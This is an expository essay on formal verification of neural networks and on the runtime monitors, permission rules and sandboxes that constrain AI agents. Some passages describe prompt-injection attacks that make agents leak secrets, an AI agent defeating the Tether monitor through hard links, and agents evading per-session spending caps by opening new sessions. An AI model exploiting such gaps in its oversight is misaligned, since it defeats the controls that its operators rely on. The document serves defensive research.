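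Retraining is usually meant to change some of a model's answers. Suppose a car's detector misses people in wheelchairs, and its developers retrain it with more pictures of them. They want new answers for those pictures and for similar ones they don't have, but they also want the detector to keep recognising everyone it recognised before. They can require the old answers on a list of test images and under small changes to each image (local robustness). To state the requirement for every possible image, they would need a definition of a pedestrian, which they never had.

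## What has been specified and proved about neural networks

Most proofs about image networks avoid the question of what a pedestrian is. They establish local robustness, which a researcher can state without describing what any picture shows. Write x for an input, such as the list of numbers that makes up a picture, and f(x) for the label the network gives it. The network is locally robust at x, within a distance ε, if

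for every x′ in which no number differs from the one in x by more than ε, f(x′) = f(x).

The property matters because networks sometimes change their answer when someone alters a picture very slightly. Testing can't rule this out because there are too many possible alterations to try. A colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If each number can rise by one, fall by one or stay the same, there are 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁵, versions of the picture.

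Local robustness requires a network to give the same answer for nearby inputs, but the answer need not be correct. A network that labels a photograph of a bird "park" is locally robust at that photograph if it gives every nearby picture the same label, and a network that answers "park" to everything is locally robust everywhere.

To exclude such networks, researchers usually start from a picture that a person has labelled and require every nearby picture to get the same label. The proof then covers only pictures close to the labelled ones. A new photograph will almost certainly differ from all of them by far more than ε, so the proof doesn't apply to it. Requiring the same label for every pair of similar pictures wouldn't fix this, because a network that uses two labels has to switch from one to the other somewhere.

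### Properties of a collision-avoidance system

Engineers have done better where the inputs are physical quantities. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles, two speeds, the time until the aircraft are no longer separated vertically, and the previous advice. Its output is either "clear of conflict" or advice to make a weak or strong turn left or right.

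The developers first computed the advice with a mathematical model that weighs the risk of collision against needless manoeuvres, and stored it in a lookup table. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. They then trained 45 small networks, each with 300 ReLUs, to reproduce the table in under 3 megabytes.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten properties of these networks. One says, roughly, that

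if the intruder is directly ahead, at a distance and speed within given ranges, the network does not answer "clear of conflict".

Every term in this property is defined by numbers that the network receives. "Directly ahead" means that an angle is close to zero, whereas "pedestrian" can't be defined as a range of pixel values. A pilot would also want this property to hold, and it covers infinitely many situations, not just inputs close to a few examples.

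Even here, the engineers got a specification wrong. One property required that "clear of conflict" never be the network's lowest-ranked answer when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested, but the failures were acceptable because the networks are biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. Another property failed because a network's output did not match the lookup table, and the engineers planned to retrain that network. A counterexample shows that a network violates a property, but people still have to decide which of the two to change.

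The ten properties do not include a guarantee that aircraft following the advice will not collide. Proving that would also require a model of how the aircraft move and how their pilots respond, which Katz and colleagues left to future work. The lookup table helped them because it already recorded what the designers wanted in each situation, and developers who train a network on photographs have no such table.

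### Bounds and cases

A verifier works with whole ranges of inputs at once. Take a tiny network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and the output

y = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁).

Each term is a ReLU. Suppose the property to prove is y ≤ 1. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first term is at most 1, and so is the second. Adding these bounds gives only y ≤ 2. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the property, because it allows both terms to be 1 at once, which can't happen.

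The verifier can recover the lost information by considering two cases:

- if x₁ ≥ x₂, the second term is 0, so y = x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1,
- if x₁ < x₂, the first term is 0, so y = x₂ − x₁ ≤ 1.

One of these cases always applies, so y ≤ 1 for every input.

A ReLU is undecided if its input could be either positive or negative. In the example, the sign of one ReLU's input determines the other's, so there are only two cases. In general, n undecided ReLUs can produce 2ⁿ cases.

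Katz and colleagues' tool, Reluplex, postpones the splitting. It first ignores the rule that relates each unit's output to its input and looks for values that satisfy everything else. It then corrects the units that break this rule one at a time, and splits a unit into two cases only after correcting it five times. Splitting about 10 percent of the units was often enough to settle the rest. The tool was still slow, and the slowest property to check took an average of 2.7 hours per network on 41 networks. On the other four, the tool ran out of time.

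### Why no verifier can be fast on every network

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but a fast method for deciding whether one exists would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

One of these is 3-SAT, in which someone has to make a list of clauses true by choosing "true" or "false" for each variable. A typical clause is "a or b or not c". Writing 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can compute whether this clause holds:

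1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − (1 − c)).

The result is 1 if at least one of the three parts is true. If a and b are 0 and c is 1, all three parts are false and the result is 0. A network can add up the results for a list of clauses, and use a few more units to rule out inputs other than 0 and 1. With 50 clauses, the sum can reach 50 only if some choice of inputs makes every clause true. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the sum can reach 50 would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

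Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, every verifier that always gives a definite answer will take impractically long on some networks. But the networks people train might be much easier to verify, and progress since 2017 suggests that many of them are.

### Better bounds

Most of that progress came from needing fewer cases. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe CROWN, a method that bounds each unit by a straight line instead of a fixed number. If a ReLU's input z lies between −1 and 1, then

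max(0, z) ≤ (z + 1) / 2.

Applying this to both terms of the example gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1) / 2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1) / 2 = 1.

The inputs cancel, so the verifier proves y ≤ 1 without splitting the problem into cases. Unlike the fixed bounds, the lines preserve the connection between the two terms.

Linear bounds are not always enough to prove a property. The claim y ≤ x₁ + x₂ is also true, but the bound y ≤ 1 doesn't prove it, since x₁ + x₂ can be as small as 0. Splitting the problem into two cases, according to which input is larger, does prove it. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then y = x₁ − x₂, which can't exceed x₁ + x₂ because x₂ is not negative. The other case works the same way.

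The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, combines the two ideas. It adjusts the slopes of the lines to make the bounds as tight as possible, splits units if the bounds don't show whether the property holds, and calculates bounds for thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor. It now solves many ACAS Xu problems in about two seconds.

Loose bounds are a bigger problem in deeper networks because each layer inherits the error from the one before. Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of CROWN's calculations with fixed bounds to save memory. This shifted the final bounds by 4 to 6 in a network with four layers, and by 750 to 790 in one with six. The bounds were still correct, but those for the six-layer network were probably too loose to prove anything useful.

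### Results of the 2026 competition

Researchers compare their verifiers every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools and a main track of 24 sets of problems. In 2025, 8 teams competed on 16 sets (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

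Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool solves it by either proving the property or finding a counterexample. α,β-CROWN came first, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 percent. It proved the property in 1,982 of these and found a counterexample in the other 1,182, more than a third of the problems it solved.

The table shows its results on five of the sets.

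| Networks | Parameters | Property | Time limit | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice in given situations | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same label for rewordings | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Photo classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | Local robustness | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Local robustness | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
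| VGG16 photo classifier | 138 million | Local robustness | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's number of parameters (mostly weights) is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool proved all 18 properties of VGG16 but left 77 unresolved for transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. Some of the VGG16 properties allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves few units undecided. Transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, multiply varying quantities together, and straight lines approximate products badly.

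The people who proposed the problems often removed the easy ones, so these percentages don't measure success rates on typical pictures. α,β-CROWN solved 63 percent of one deliberately hard set of 60 problems, which covered six networks. When the set's proposer ran the same tool on all 60,000 test properties of those networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property, it ran out of time on only 5 percent.

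Developers had trained those six networks to be easy to verify, however, which made them less accurate. Two of them sort small photographs into ten classes, and their answers must stay the same when each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, changes by up to 8. They label about 57 percent of unaltered photographs correctly, and the verifier could certify a correct, robust answer for about 35 percent. Ordinary networks label well over 90 percent of them correctly, so a firm that wanted the proof would have to accept a much less accurate product.

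### How far to trust a verifier's answer

Theorem-proving AI doesn't have to be trustworthy, because a small checker examines every proof. Most neural network verifiers don't offer this protection, so when one reports that a property holds, the user has to trust the whole program. In the 2026 competition, the winner returned one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while two other tools returned 58 and 94 such answers.

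The organisers can detect a false proof when another tool finds a counterexample, but for many problems no tool does. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, while the overall winner did so for 123. ACT may have found a better method, but this set is not a good test of whether a tool's proofs are correct, because the proposers had removed the problems for which they could find counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal for the competition is for tools to produce proofs that others can check.

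Most verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while a computer rounds the result of almost every operation. A property that holds by a tiny margin in exact arithmetic could therefore fail when the network runs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes this as a gap in existing techniques and analyzes the code that runs, including its rounding. The largest networks it tests have 170,000 parameters.

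### Language models

The largest open-weight language models have about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG16 and 13 million times as many as the vision transformers in the competition. The newest formal results on language models are mostly about small or old models.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* comes closest to verifying a whole model. The 2026 paper covers all 124 million parameters of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. A language model turns each piece of text, called a token, into a list of numbers and predicts the next token. The property to be verified is that small changes to those numbers don't change the prediction. The method estimates how much a change affects the prediction, then multiplies the estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54 percent of the samples for changes of up to 0.002. Raising the factor to 2 lowered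 this to 40 percent but eliminated the false certificates that the researchers had found.

The factor was chosen because it worked on 450 test cases, so the certificates are good evidence but not proofs. The property is also very weak, because changing a word usually moves these numbers by much more than 0.002. The certificate therefore probably covers no other sentence a user could type.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) study real changes of wording. Researchers often explain a language model using a second, simpler network that imitates one of its layers and has units that are easier to label. In one example, a request about growing a pathogen activates units labelled with the biological sense of "culture". Replacing a word with a synonym makes units about workplace culture the most active, so a safety auditor who relied on them would let the request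 through.

Ladner and Althoff verify how closely the imitation matches the layer. If h is the signal that enters the layer, they look for the smallest δ such that

for every h in a region around the original sentence, no number in layer(h) differs from the one in imitation(h) by more than δ.

Researchers use a region because listing every reworded sentence would take too long. If each of ten words has five alternatives, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. Ideally, researchers would start with a region that contains all the rewordings and follow it through the whole model. Verifiers can't yet do this, so researchers build a separate region at each layer from examples of reworded sentences. Each proof therefore covers only one layer, and the regions aren't guaranteed to contain every rewording.

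With that restriction, Ladner and Althoff obtained bounds for GPT-2 and for models with one to two billion parameters. They doubt that the imitations in GPT-2's later layers, which were less accurate, still support meaningful explanations. Retraining one imitation for verification cut the bound by about 90 percent. Even then, they could prove for only two or three of its 20 most active units that the unit would stay among the most active after a rewording. They attribute this partly to GPT-2 itself, which changes its predicted token for 21 percent of single-synonym swaps.

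Bounds for transformers are improving. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) verified many robustness properties that earlier methods could not, and their method's advantage grew with network depth (*Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*). This helps with one of the main obstacles, but current language models are still beyond what such methods can verify.

Some researchers settle for a probability instead. If 3,000 randomly chosen answers include no unsafe one, a standard statistical rule gives 95 percent confidence that the model's rate of unsafe answers is below about 0.1 percent, whatever the model's size. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims for rigorous bounds on events too rare for simple sampling to measure well, and says that most existing methods give only estimates. Such a bound applies only to the kind of prompts the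 researchers sampled, and an attacker will look for other kinds. Somebody also has to define "unsafe".

### Proofs based on understanding a network

All of these methods calculate bounds without knowing what a network is doing. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to shorten proofs by first working out how the network gets its answers. The researchers trained small transformers to return the largest of K numbers and proved lower bounds on their accuracy:

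the share of all possible inputs for which f(x) = max(x₁, …, x_K) is at least b.

This specification is complete because it defines the right answer for every input, which local robustness does not. One way to prove that the network meets it is to run the network on every input. A computer can do this if K is 4 and each number lies between 0 and 63, since there are only 64⁴, or about 17 million, inputs, but if K is 20 there are more than 10³⁶, which is too many to test.

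A researcher who understands the network can skip most of this work. For example, a proof that one part of the network always gives the most weight to the largest number covers a huge number of inputs at once. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies and tested them on networks from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and a more faithful understanding gave better bounds.

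The main difficulty was that a trained network follows its algorithm only approximately, and the deviations look like noise. Unless a proof calculates this noise exactly, it has to assume the worst case, and these worst cases accumulate across steps. This happened in small transformers trained on a single simple task. A model that has learned thousands of tasks probably contains far more noise that nobody can summarise.

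In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) isolates the part of a transformer responsible for one behaviour and turns an explanation of that part into claims that a solver can check. The claims cover a finite set of inputs and a chosen list of candidate tokens. The solver can refute an explanation that had looked convincing on examples, but the result doesn't extend to inputs outside the set.

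### Whether any proof captures what users want

A few networks in the 2026 competition have properties that come close to what their users mean by correct behaviour. The best example is a learned index, a network that predicts where a database has stored a record. Suppose the records are in order, p(k) is the true position of the record with key k, and a verifier proves that

for every key k, |f(k) − p(k)| ≤ 100.

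Some neural networks speed up database searches by predicting a record's position. If a proof shows that the prediction is always within 100 positions of the correct one, the database can search that range and will always find the record, so the user doesn't need the prediction to be exact. This property could be specified because the database already contains every right answer. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties in the set that includes these networks, although the proposers had simplified the networks for a competition.

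Control systems are another good case. Some competition networks come with a second network that marks out a set of safe states. The property to prove is that every state in the set obeys the safety rules and that the system never leaves the set once inside. This property covers the system's whole range of operation and matches what an engineer means by safe. But the networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and deal with two to six quantities, such as position and speed. The proof also depends on a model of how the machine moves, which for one set of drone properties is itself a small trained network that approximates the physics.

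Researchers have also tried this with language, using two sentence classifiers. One is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, so that a chatbot can answer honestly. The other deals with medical questions. The researchers generated rewordings of each sentence, partly with a language model, and used a larger, unverified network to turn each rewording into 30 numbers. The property holds if the classifier gives the right label to every point in the smallest 30-dimensional box containing these rewordings.

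The box is a sensible attempt to define "means the same", but it only approximates meaning. It can leave out a rewording that nobody generated and include points that correspond to no sentence. α,β-CROWN refuted 662 of the 1,080 properties, but it isn't clear how many of the counterexamples a user could trigger. Even if a classifier passed every test, the proof would show only that it recognises the question, not that the chatbot answers honestly.

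Researchers in the field know that verifiers check less than a full specification. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) deliberately calls what verifiers check "properties" instead of "specifications". No published proof about a language model establishes that its answers are true, helpful or safe.

### Computation or specification

A developer trying to verify a language model would first be limited by computation, even if every property of interest could be specified exactly. For example, it is easy to state exactly that a model never outputs a particular password, whatever the prompt, but nobody can prove this about a current model by analysing its weights. Nor can anyone prove in this way that a large language model correctly finds the largest of K numbers when K is large.

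Unlimited computation would remove that limit, but the resulting proofs would reveal little about most of what users care about. A verifier could then prove local robustness for any prompt, but robustness is not obviously what a user wants from a language model. If someone replaces "big" with "large", a different next word may be just as good, and changing one word in a question about medicines may completely change the right answer. Truthfulness and helpfulness would still have no formula for a verifier to prove.

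Computation is less of a limit for smaller networks. Verifiers can already resolve most queries about photo classifiers trained for verification, but they prove only local robustness. Faster verifiers would certify more pictures but would not help anyone define a pedestrian. In aircraft control and databases, engineers can often specify what they want, and faster verifiers would let them use larger networks. Computation and specification both matter, but specification would remain the obstacle for perception and conversation even if verifiers were fast enough.

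### Whether AI provers have changed the limit

AI has made building a verifier much less work. Two people at Stony Brook University had Claude Code write vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, over two months. It solved 3,108 problems in the main track, only 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, which builds on years of research, and it returned no wrong answers. Vibecheck mostly combines known techniques, though its developers think its method of splitting cases may be new.

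This is an impressive result, but the number of cases grows for vibecheck just as it does for competing verifiers. More hardware doesn't remove that growth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread a verifier over two graphics processors and halved the peak memory each one needed, from about 27 to 13.5 gigabytes, which makes room for larger networks. But each additional undecided unit can double the number of cases, so in the worst case a second processor offsets the work added by only one more unit.

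Theory also suggests that AI will help less with verifying neural networks than with verifying ordinary software. Programmers usually have a reason to think their code works, and a prover can turn that reason into a proof. But a network may be robust around a particular image for no reason that anyone could state briefly. Because finding a counterexample is NP-complete, most computer scientists would expect some true robustness properties to have no short proof in any system, including Lean, for even a more capable AI to find.

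Trained networks may have more structure than worst-case networks. If they do, AI could help most by working out how a network computes its answers and turning that into a short proof, as Gross and colleagues did by hand for small transformers. The machine-written proofs of 2026 about Signal, Python and the 123 libraries all concern code that people wrote, and nobody has yet published a comparable proof about what a large language model has learned.

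## How much can be guaranteed by verifying the software around a learned component

Engineers can verify the software that controls what a learned component's outputs may do, without verifying the component itself. A language model can pay a bill, or a neural network steer a drone, only if another program sends the payment or passes the commands to the motors. People write those programs, so engineers can specify when they must block an action. The gatekeepers in Guaranteed Safe AI are based on the same idea, but many simpler systems need only a small model of the world, such as how fast a drone can brake.

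### A monitor and a backup controller

Suppose a neural network flies a drone towards a wall. The drone is d metres away, moves at v metres per second and can brake at b metres per second squared. It needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so it can still avoid the wall as long as

d ≥ v² / (2b).

The combinations of distance and speed that satisfy this inequality form the safe set. Ten times a second, the software does the following:

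1. The network proposes an acceleration.
2. A checker calculates the distance and speed a tenth of a second later and tests whether they are still in the safe set.
3. If they are, the drone carries out the proposal. Otherwise a backup controller brakes.

Suppose the drone can brake at 5 metres per second squared (b), is flying at 10 metres per second (v) and is 11.2 metres from the wall (d). If the network proposes accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, the checker rejects the proposal because the drone would end up 10.19 metres from the wall and need 10.40 metres to stop. If the network proposes holding the speed steady, the checker accepts because the drone would end up 10.2 metres from the wall and need 10 metres to stop.

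The proof that the drone never hits the wall uses induction. The drone starts in the safe set, and the checker accepts only proposals that keep it there. Braking also keeps it there, because the stopping distance shrinks by as much as the distance to the wall. The proof doesn't depend on any property of the network, so developers can retrain the network without redoing the proof.

Engineers call this the Simplex architecture. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), the main controller can be a neural network, complex software or a human pilot. The backup only has to be simple enough to verify. It doesn't have to match the main controller's abilities, a point that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls fundamental to the design.

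A safe drone may still be useless. *SOTER* (2018) describes a drone that has to patrol a city by repeatedly visiting every surveillance point without hitting an obstacle. A drone that only hovers in place would avoid the obstacles but fail to patrol the city.

The proof also depends on accurate physical values, such as the braking rate. If a tailwind cuts the drone's braking to 4 metres per second squared, it needs 12.5 metres to stop from 10 metres per second. A checker still set to 5 metres per second squared would let the drone get as close as 10 metres to the wall before braking, and the drone would hit it.

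### Results from aircraft and drones

Airliners already use a version of this design. The Boeing 777 has a complex controller that performs well in a wide range of conditions. According to *Certified Control* (2021), a second controller, based on the simpler control laws of the older 747, keeps the aircraft within the limits of those laws.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flight tests of a related method on a modified F-16 fighter. The software blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller to keep the aircraft within its limits. In September 2024 it passed all 14 tests, including some in which the pilot tried to break the limits. If the tests were random samples, 14 successes would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 19 percent, so most of the confidence has to come from the mathematics and the model of the aircraft. The tests used a human pilot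 rather than a network. A network might produce stranger commands, but the safety argument doesn't depend on where the commands come from.

Building a verified backup can be difficult too. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof of the backup with checks while the system runs, so engineers can use hard-to-verify controllers as both the main controller and the backup. The paper proves that the architecture is safe. In a case study with groups of F-16s, the architecture provably prevented collisions even though the neural networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

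A filter can also fail to improve safety. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) studied networks that keep small drones apart when satellite navigation is unreliable. A filter that used a worst-case estimate of the drones' positions to override the networks' actions produced no measurable gain in safety. Giving the networks the same estimate and leaving their actions alone cut near collisions by 90 percent. The filter looked only one step ahead, and its overrides disrupted the multi-step manoeuvres the networks had learned for keeping the drones apart. This result is consistent with the proof about the wall, because that proof relies on a backup that works from every safe state, and a one-step check without such a backup guarantees much less.

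### Shielding a system while it learns

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, but some errors are too serious to allow even once. A shield applies the same kind of check during training. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) describes a shield that replaces an action with a fallback whenever it cannot prove the action safe in a model of the environment.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works through an example in a small grid world, where an agent has to cross slippery ground beside lava. The software calculates the risk of every move in every position and follows a rule of the form

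allow move a in position s only if risk(s, a) ≤ λ.

Here risk(s, a) is the probability of ever landing in the lava after that move if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on, and λ is a threshold the developer chooses.

The developer of a grid world knows how slippery the ground is, but in other settings someone has to estimate it. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that errors in the estimate undermine the guarantee. Suppose a robot slips on 10 percent of its moves along a ledge. It has a 12 percent chance (0.9²⁰) of making 20 trial moves without slipping. A shield that set the risk to zero based on those trials would let the robot walk along the ledge.

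The robust method uses a range of plausible probabilities and plans for the worst of them. After 20 moves without a slip, the upper limit on the true slip rate is 14 percent at 95 percent confidence, so a shield with a 5 percent threshold blocks the ledge. After 100 moves without a slip, the limit falls to 3 percent and the shield allows the ledge. The guarantee holds with high confidence, not certainty, and the robot has to collect the data somewhere before the shield can rely on it.

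### Permission rules for software agents

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools, for example to issue refunds or edit files. In March 2026, Amazon Web Services released a product for controlling such agents (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). Each request from the agent to a tool passes through a gateway, which checks it against rules written in the policy language Cedar. If the agent asks for a $700 refund and the rules permit refunds only below $500, the gateway denies the request and the refund tool never runs.

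Cedar denies any action that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids an action overrides any rule that permits it. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* adds that a rule can draw on facts the model cannot alter. In one example, a customer's tier comes from a login token, so the model can't obtain a discount by claiming the customer is a platinum member.

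The engine that applies these rules is only partly proved. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes a Lean model of it, with 1,673 lines of definitions and 5,714 lines of proof. The proofs establish, for example, that the model denies a request whenever any "forbid" rule applies. Customers run a separate Rust program of about 15,700 lines, which the team compares with the Lean model on millions of random inputs. Proof attempts exposed four bugs and testing exposed 21 more. In 2024 the team judged that tools for verifying Rust directly were not yet adequate, but the machine-written proofs about compiled programs from 2026 suggest that it may now be practical to prove that the Rust program matches the model.

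Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, proved properties of PocketFlow, a deliberately small agent framework that carries out the actions a model chooses. They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and represented the AI as a procedure with no body, so the proof has to hold for any action of the permitted types that the AI might return. It shows that an agent in their setup can read files only inside its workspace, call only listed tools, and take only a limited number of steps. A more capable or more hostile model therefore cannot get round these limits by choosing its actions cleverly.

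### What a payment rule guarantees

A firm might require that no agent make a payment above $100 without approval. For every payment p,

if amount(p) > 100, then an approval of p came before p.

Both terms refer to records that software can store, so a checker can evaluate the rule exactly. If every payment has to pass the checker, and the checker refuses every payment that breaks the rule, then no such payment goes through, whatever the model does.

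The rule guarantees only that, so an agent can still make 50 payments of $100 each to a thief without asking anyone. Cedar cannot limit the total because it evaluates each request separately.

In 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier actions. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives a rule that permits a share sale only if a matching approval came within the previous hour. The rule checks that an approval tool returned "approved". It is up to the firm to make sure a person thinks about the request first, and people who must approve hundreds of requests may stop reading them.

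Rules about sequences are easy to get wrong. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) gives the example of an agent with a $5,000 cap on transfers that requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, for a total of $6,000, because none has completed yet. Changing one word makes the rule add up requests instead, and it then denies the third. Cedar comes with a tool that analyses rules mathematically, but the tool doesn't work on Dogwood's rules about history, which are probably the ones firms most need help with.

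For "no misleading advice", the rule would be that for every answer r,

if misleading(r), then the software does not send r.

The checker can block a message as easily as a payment, but nobody can specify "misleading" precisely enough for it to check, for the same reasons that nobody can specify truthfulness. If a second network judged each answer, the guarantee would cover only the answers that network flagged, as with the network that stood in for the definition of a stop sign. Moon and Varshney therefore exclude truthfulness and deception from what their method can guarantee. A checker could enforce a clinic's rule that a doctor must approve every answer, but the doctor would then have to recognise the misleading ones.

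### How tighter rules make agents less useful

An attacker can hide instructions in a document that an agent will read, a technique called prompt injection. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor called FORGE that records which earlier events might have influenced each action. One of its rules blocks a message to an outsider if the message depends on both untrusted text and sensitive data. In a small test, an agent sent secrets to the attacker in all five trials when it had only a written instruction not to leak data, but never when FORGE was monitoring it.

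FORGE was compared with a stricter policy that controls all information flows on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. All agents in the comparison also received repeated reminders of the user's request.

| Rules | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| FORGE | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| Stricter information-flow policy | 33.2% | 34.4% |

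FORGE reduced the attack success rate from 14.1 to 0.9 percent, and the stricter policy was about equally secure. When not under attack, the agent completed about a quarter fewer tasks with FORGE than with no rules, and about 60 percent fewer with the stricter policy. Many legitimate tasks involve the same steps as the attacks such a rule is meant to stop. For example, an employee may well want an agent to read a supplier's letter, consult a private price list and send a reply.

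Rules can sometimes make an agent more useful. In simulated customer service for an airline, FORGE raised the share of tasks completed from 74.7 to 81.5 percent. Completing a task included following the airline's policy, and the agent could correct its mistake after an action was refused. Rules are likely to reduce usefulness most where they only approximate what the firm wants.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) comes closer to separating harmful commands from harmless ones. Its monitor first runs each command in a disposable copy of the computer's files and observes what it does. Suppose an agent uploads a public report, copies a confidential list over that report, and uploads the report again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows the first and blocks the second because it marked the report as sensitive after the agent copied the list over it. Sistla and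 colleagues also proved in Lean that Tether's 24 rules ensure seven broader properties over sequences of actions of any length. One of these properties is that secret data never leaves the local network.

Tether blocked all 344 attacks of the kinds it can observe and wrongly stopped 4.7 percent of harmless runs. A monitor based on a language model caught 91.6 percent of the same attacks and wrongly stopped 9.7 percent of harmless runs. When the researchers gave that monitor Tether's rules in writing, its false alarms fell to 3.5 percent, but it caught only 89.2 percent of attacks. The comparison favours Tether because it leaves out attacks that Tether cannot observe, and because the researchers had refined the rules on runs from the benchmarks.

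Even a low rate of false alarms can be a nuisance. If one run in 1,000 is an attack, a false-alarm rate of 4.7 percent means about 47 false alarms for every real attack. Some false alarms come from searches that open every file in a folder, including secret ones whose contents the agent never uses.

Sistla and colleagues found that 28 percent of the further cases they examined on one benchmark, and 22 percent on the other, required a judgement about content. For example, an agent with permission to edit a program can add malicious code to it. The edit breaks no rule about files or networks, so a checker could catch it only if somebody had specified what the program should do.

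### Turning written policies into rules

Most firms write their policies in ordinary language, and agents don't reliably follow them. In *NOMOS*, Yu (2026) tested an agent based on a model with 26 billion parameters and found that 36.8 percent of its actions that changed data broke the written policy, even under the more permissive of two readings of a clause about confirmation. Anyone who turns such an ambiguous clause into a formal rule has to choose a reading.

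Language models can translate written policies into formal rules. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026), one model wrote Cedar rules and another criticised them. On a medical benchmark, the resulting rules covered substantially more of the written policy than earlier hand-coded ones. AWS offers a similar service that also checks the rules mathematically. This check can detect a rule that no customer can satisfy, such as one requiring membership of both the gold and the platinum tier, and it shows which requests a change to the rules would newly allow.

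These checks find rules that make no sense, but they can't detect a sensible rule that differs from what the firm wanted, such as a limit of $500 instead of $50. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) concludes that existing systems give strong guarantees only if the policy is correct, and that the usual translation by a language model provides no assurance of that. Reading a dozen refund rules is still far easier than reading the formal definition of a processor. AWS expects auditors with no technical background to be able to read such rules, which would remove one of the oldest objections to formal specification, at least for rules this simple.

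### When the deployed system differs from the model

FORGE's guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor and the monitor's records of events are accurate. Moon and Varshney make a similar assumption, that the agent can affect the world only through the verified interface. If a developer adds a tool that runs any command the agent types, the proof about the listed tools remains valid but hardly restricts the agent, because that tool can do almost anything.

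Ordinary configuration choices can also leave gaps. Dogwood's limits apply within a session, and the program that calls the gateway supplies the session's identifier. Each new session restarts the count, so if an agent with a $5,000 cap can start sessions itself, it could transfer $5,000 in each of ten sessions. The rules about history also don't control requests between a gateway and a target in a different AWS account or region. A firm that moves the gateway or the target to another account or region could lose the protection without changing its rules.

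Testing is a good way to look for such gaps. Sistla and colleagues had an AI agent try to defeat Tether, and 40 percent of its attempts succeeded against the first version. One weakness was that the monitor did not track hard links, which give a file a second name. After two rounds of repairs, no attempt succeeded. The Lean proofs could not have revealed these gaps, because the proofs cover the rules and assume that the monitor describes each command correctly. Similar false assumptions caused most of the bugs in verified distributed systems.

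Specifications can also fail here. Moon and Varshney had language models write the specification for PocketFlow. When the template they supplied had no suitable place to record what an agent did, a model that could see the code sometimes left the relevant record empty. The rule about that record then held trivially because the record was empty, but the specification still passed all three of their quality checks.

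### Proofs about the code that runs a model

Below the agent framework, an operating system or sandbox must isolate the agent's programs from the rest of the machine. *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System* (2025) concerns a checker that inspects ARM64 programs before they run. A formal proof now shows that no program the checker accepts can read outside its own region of memory. Earlier versions let some programs escape because the developers had not realised that certain permitted instructions could change the processor's registers.

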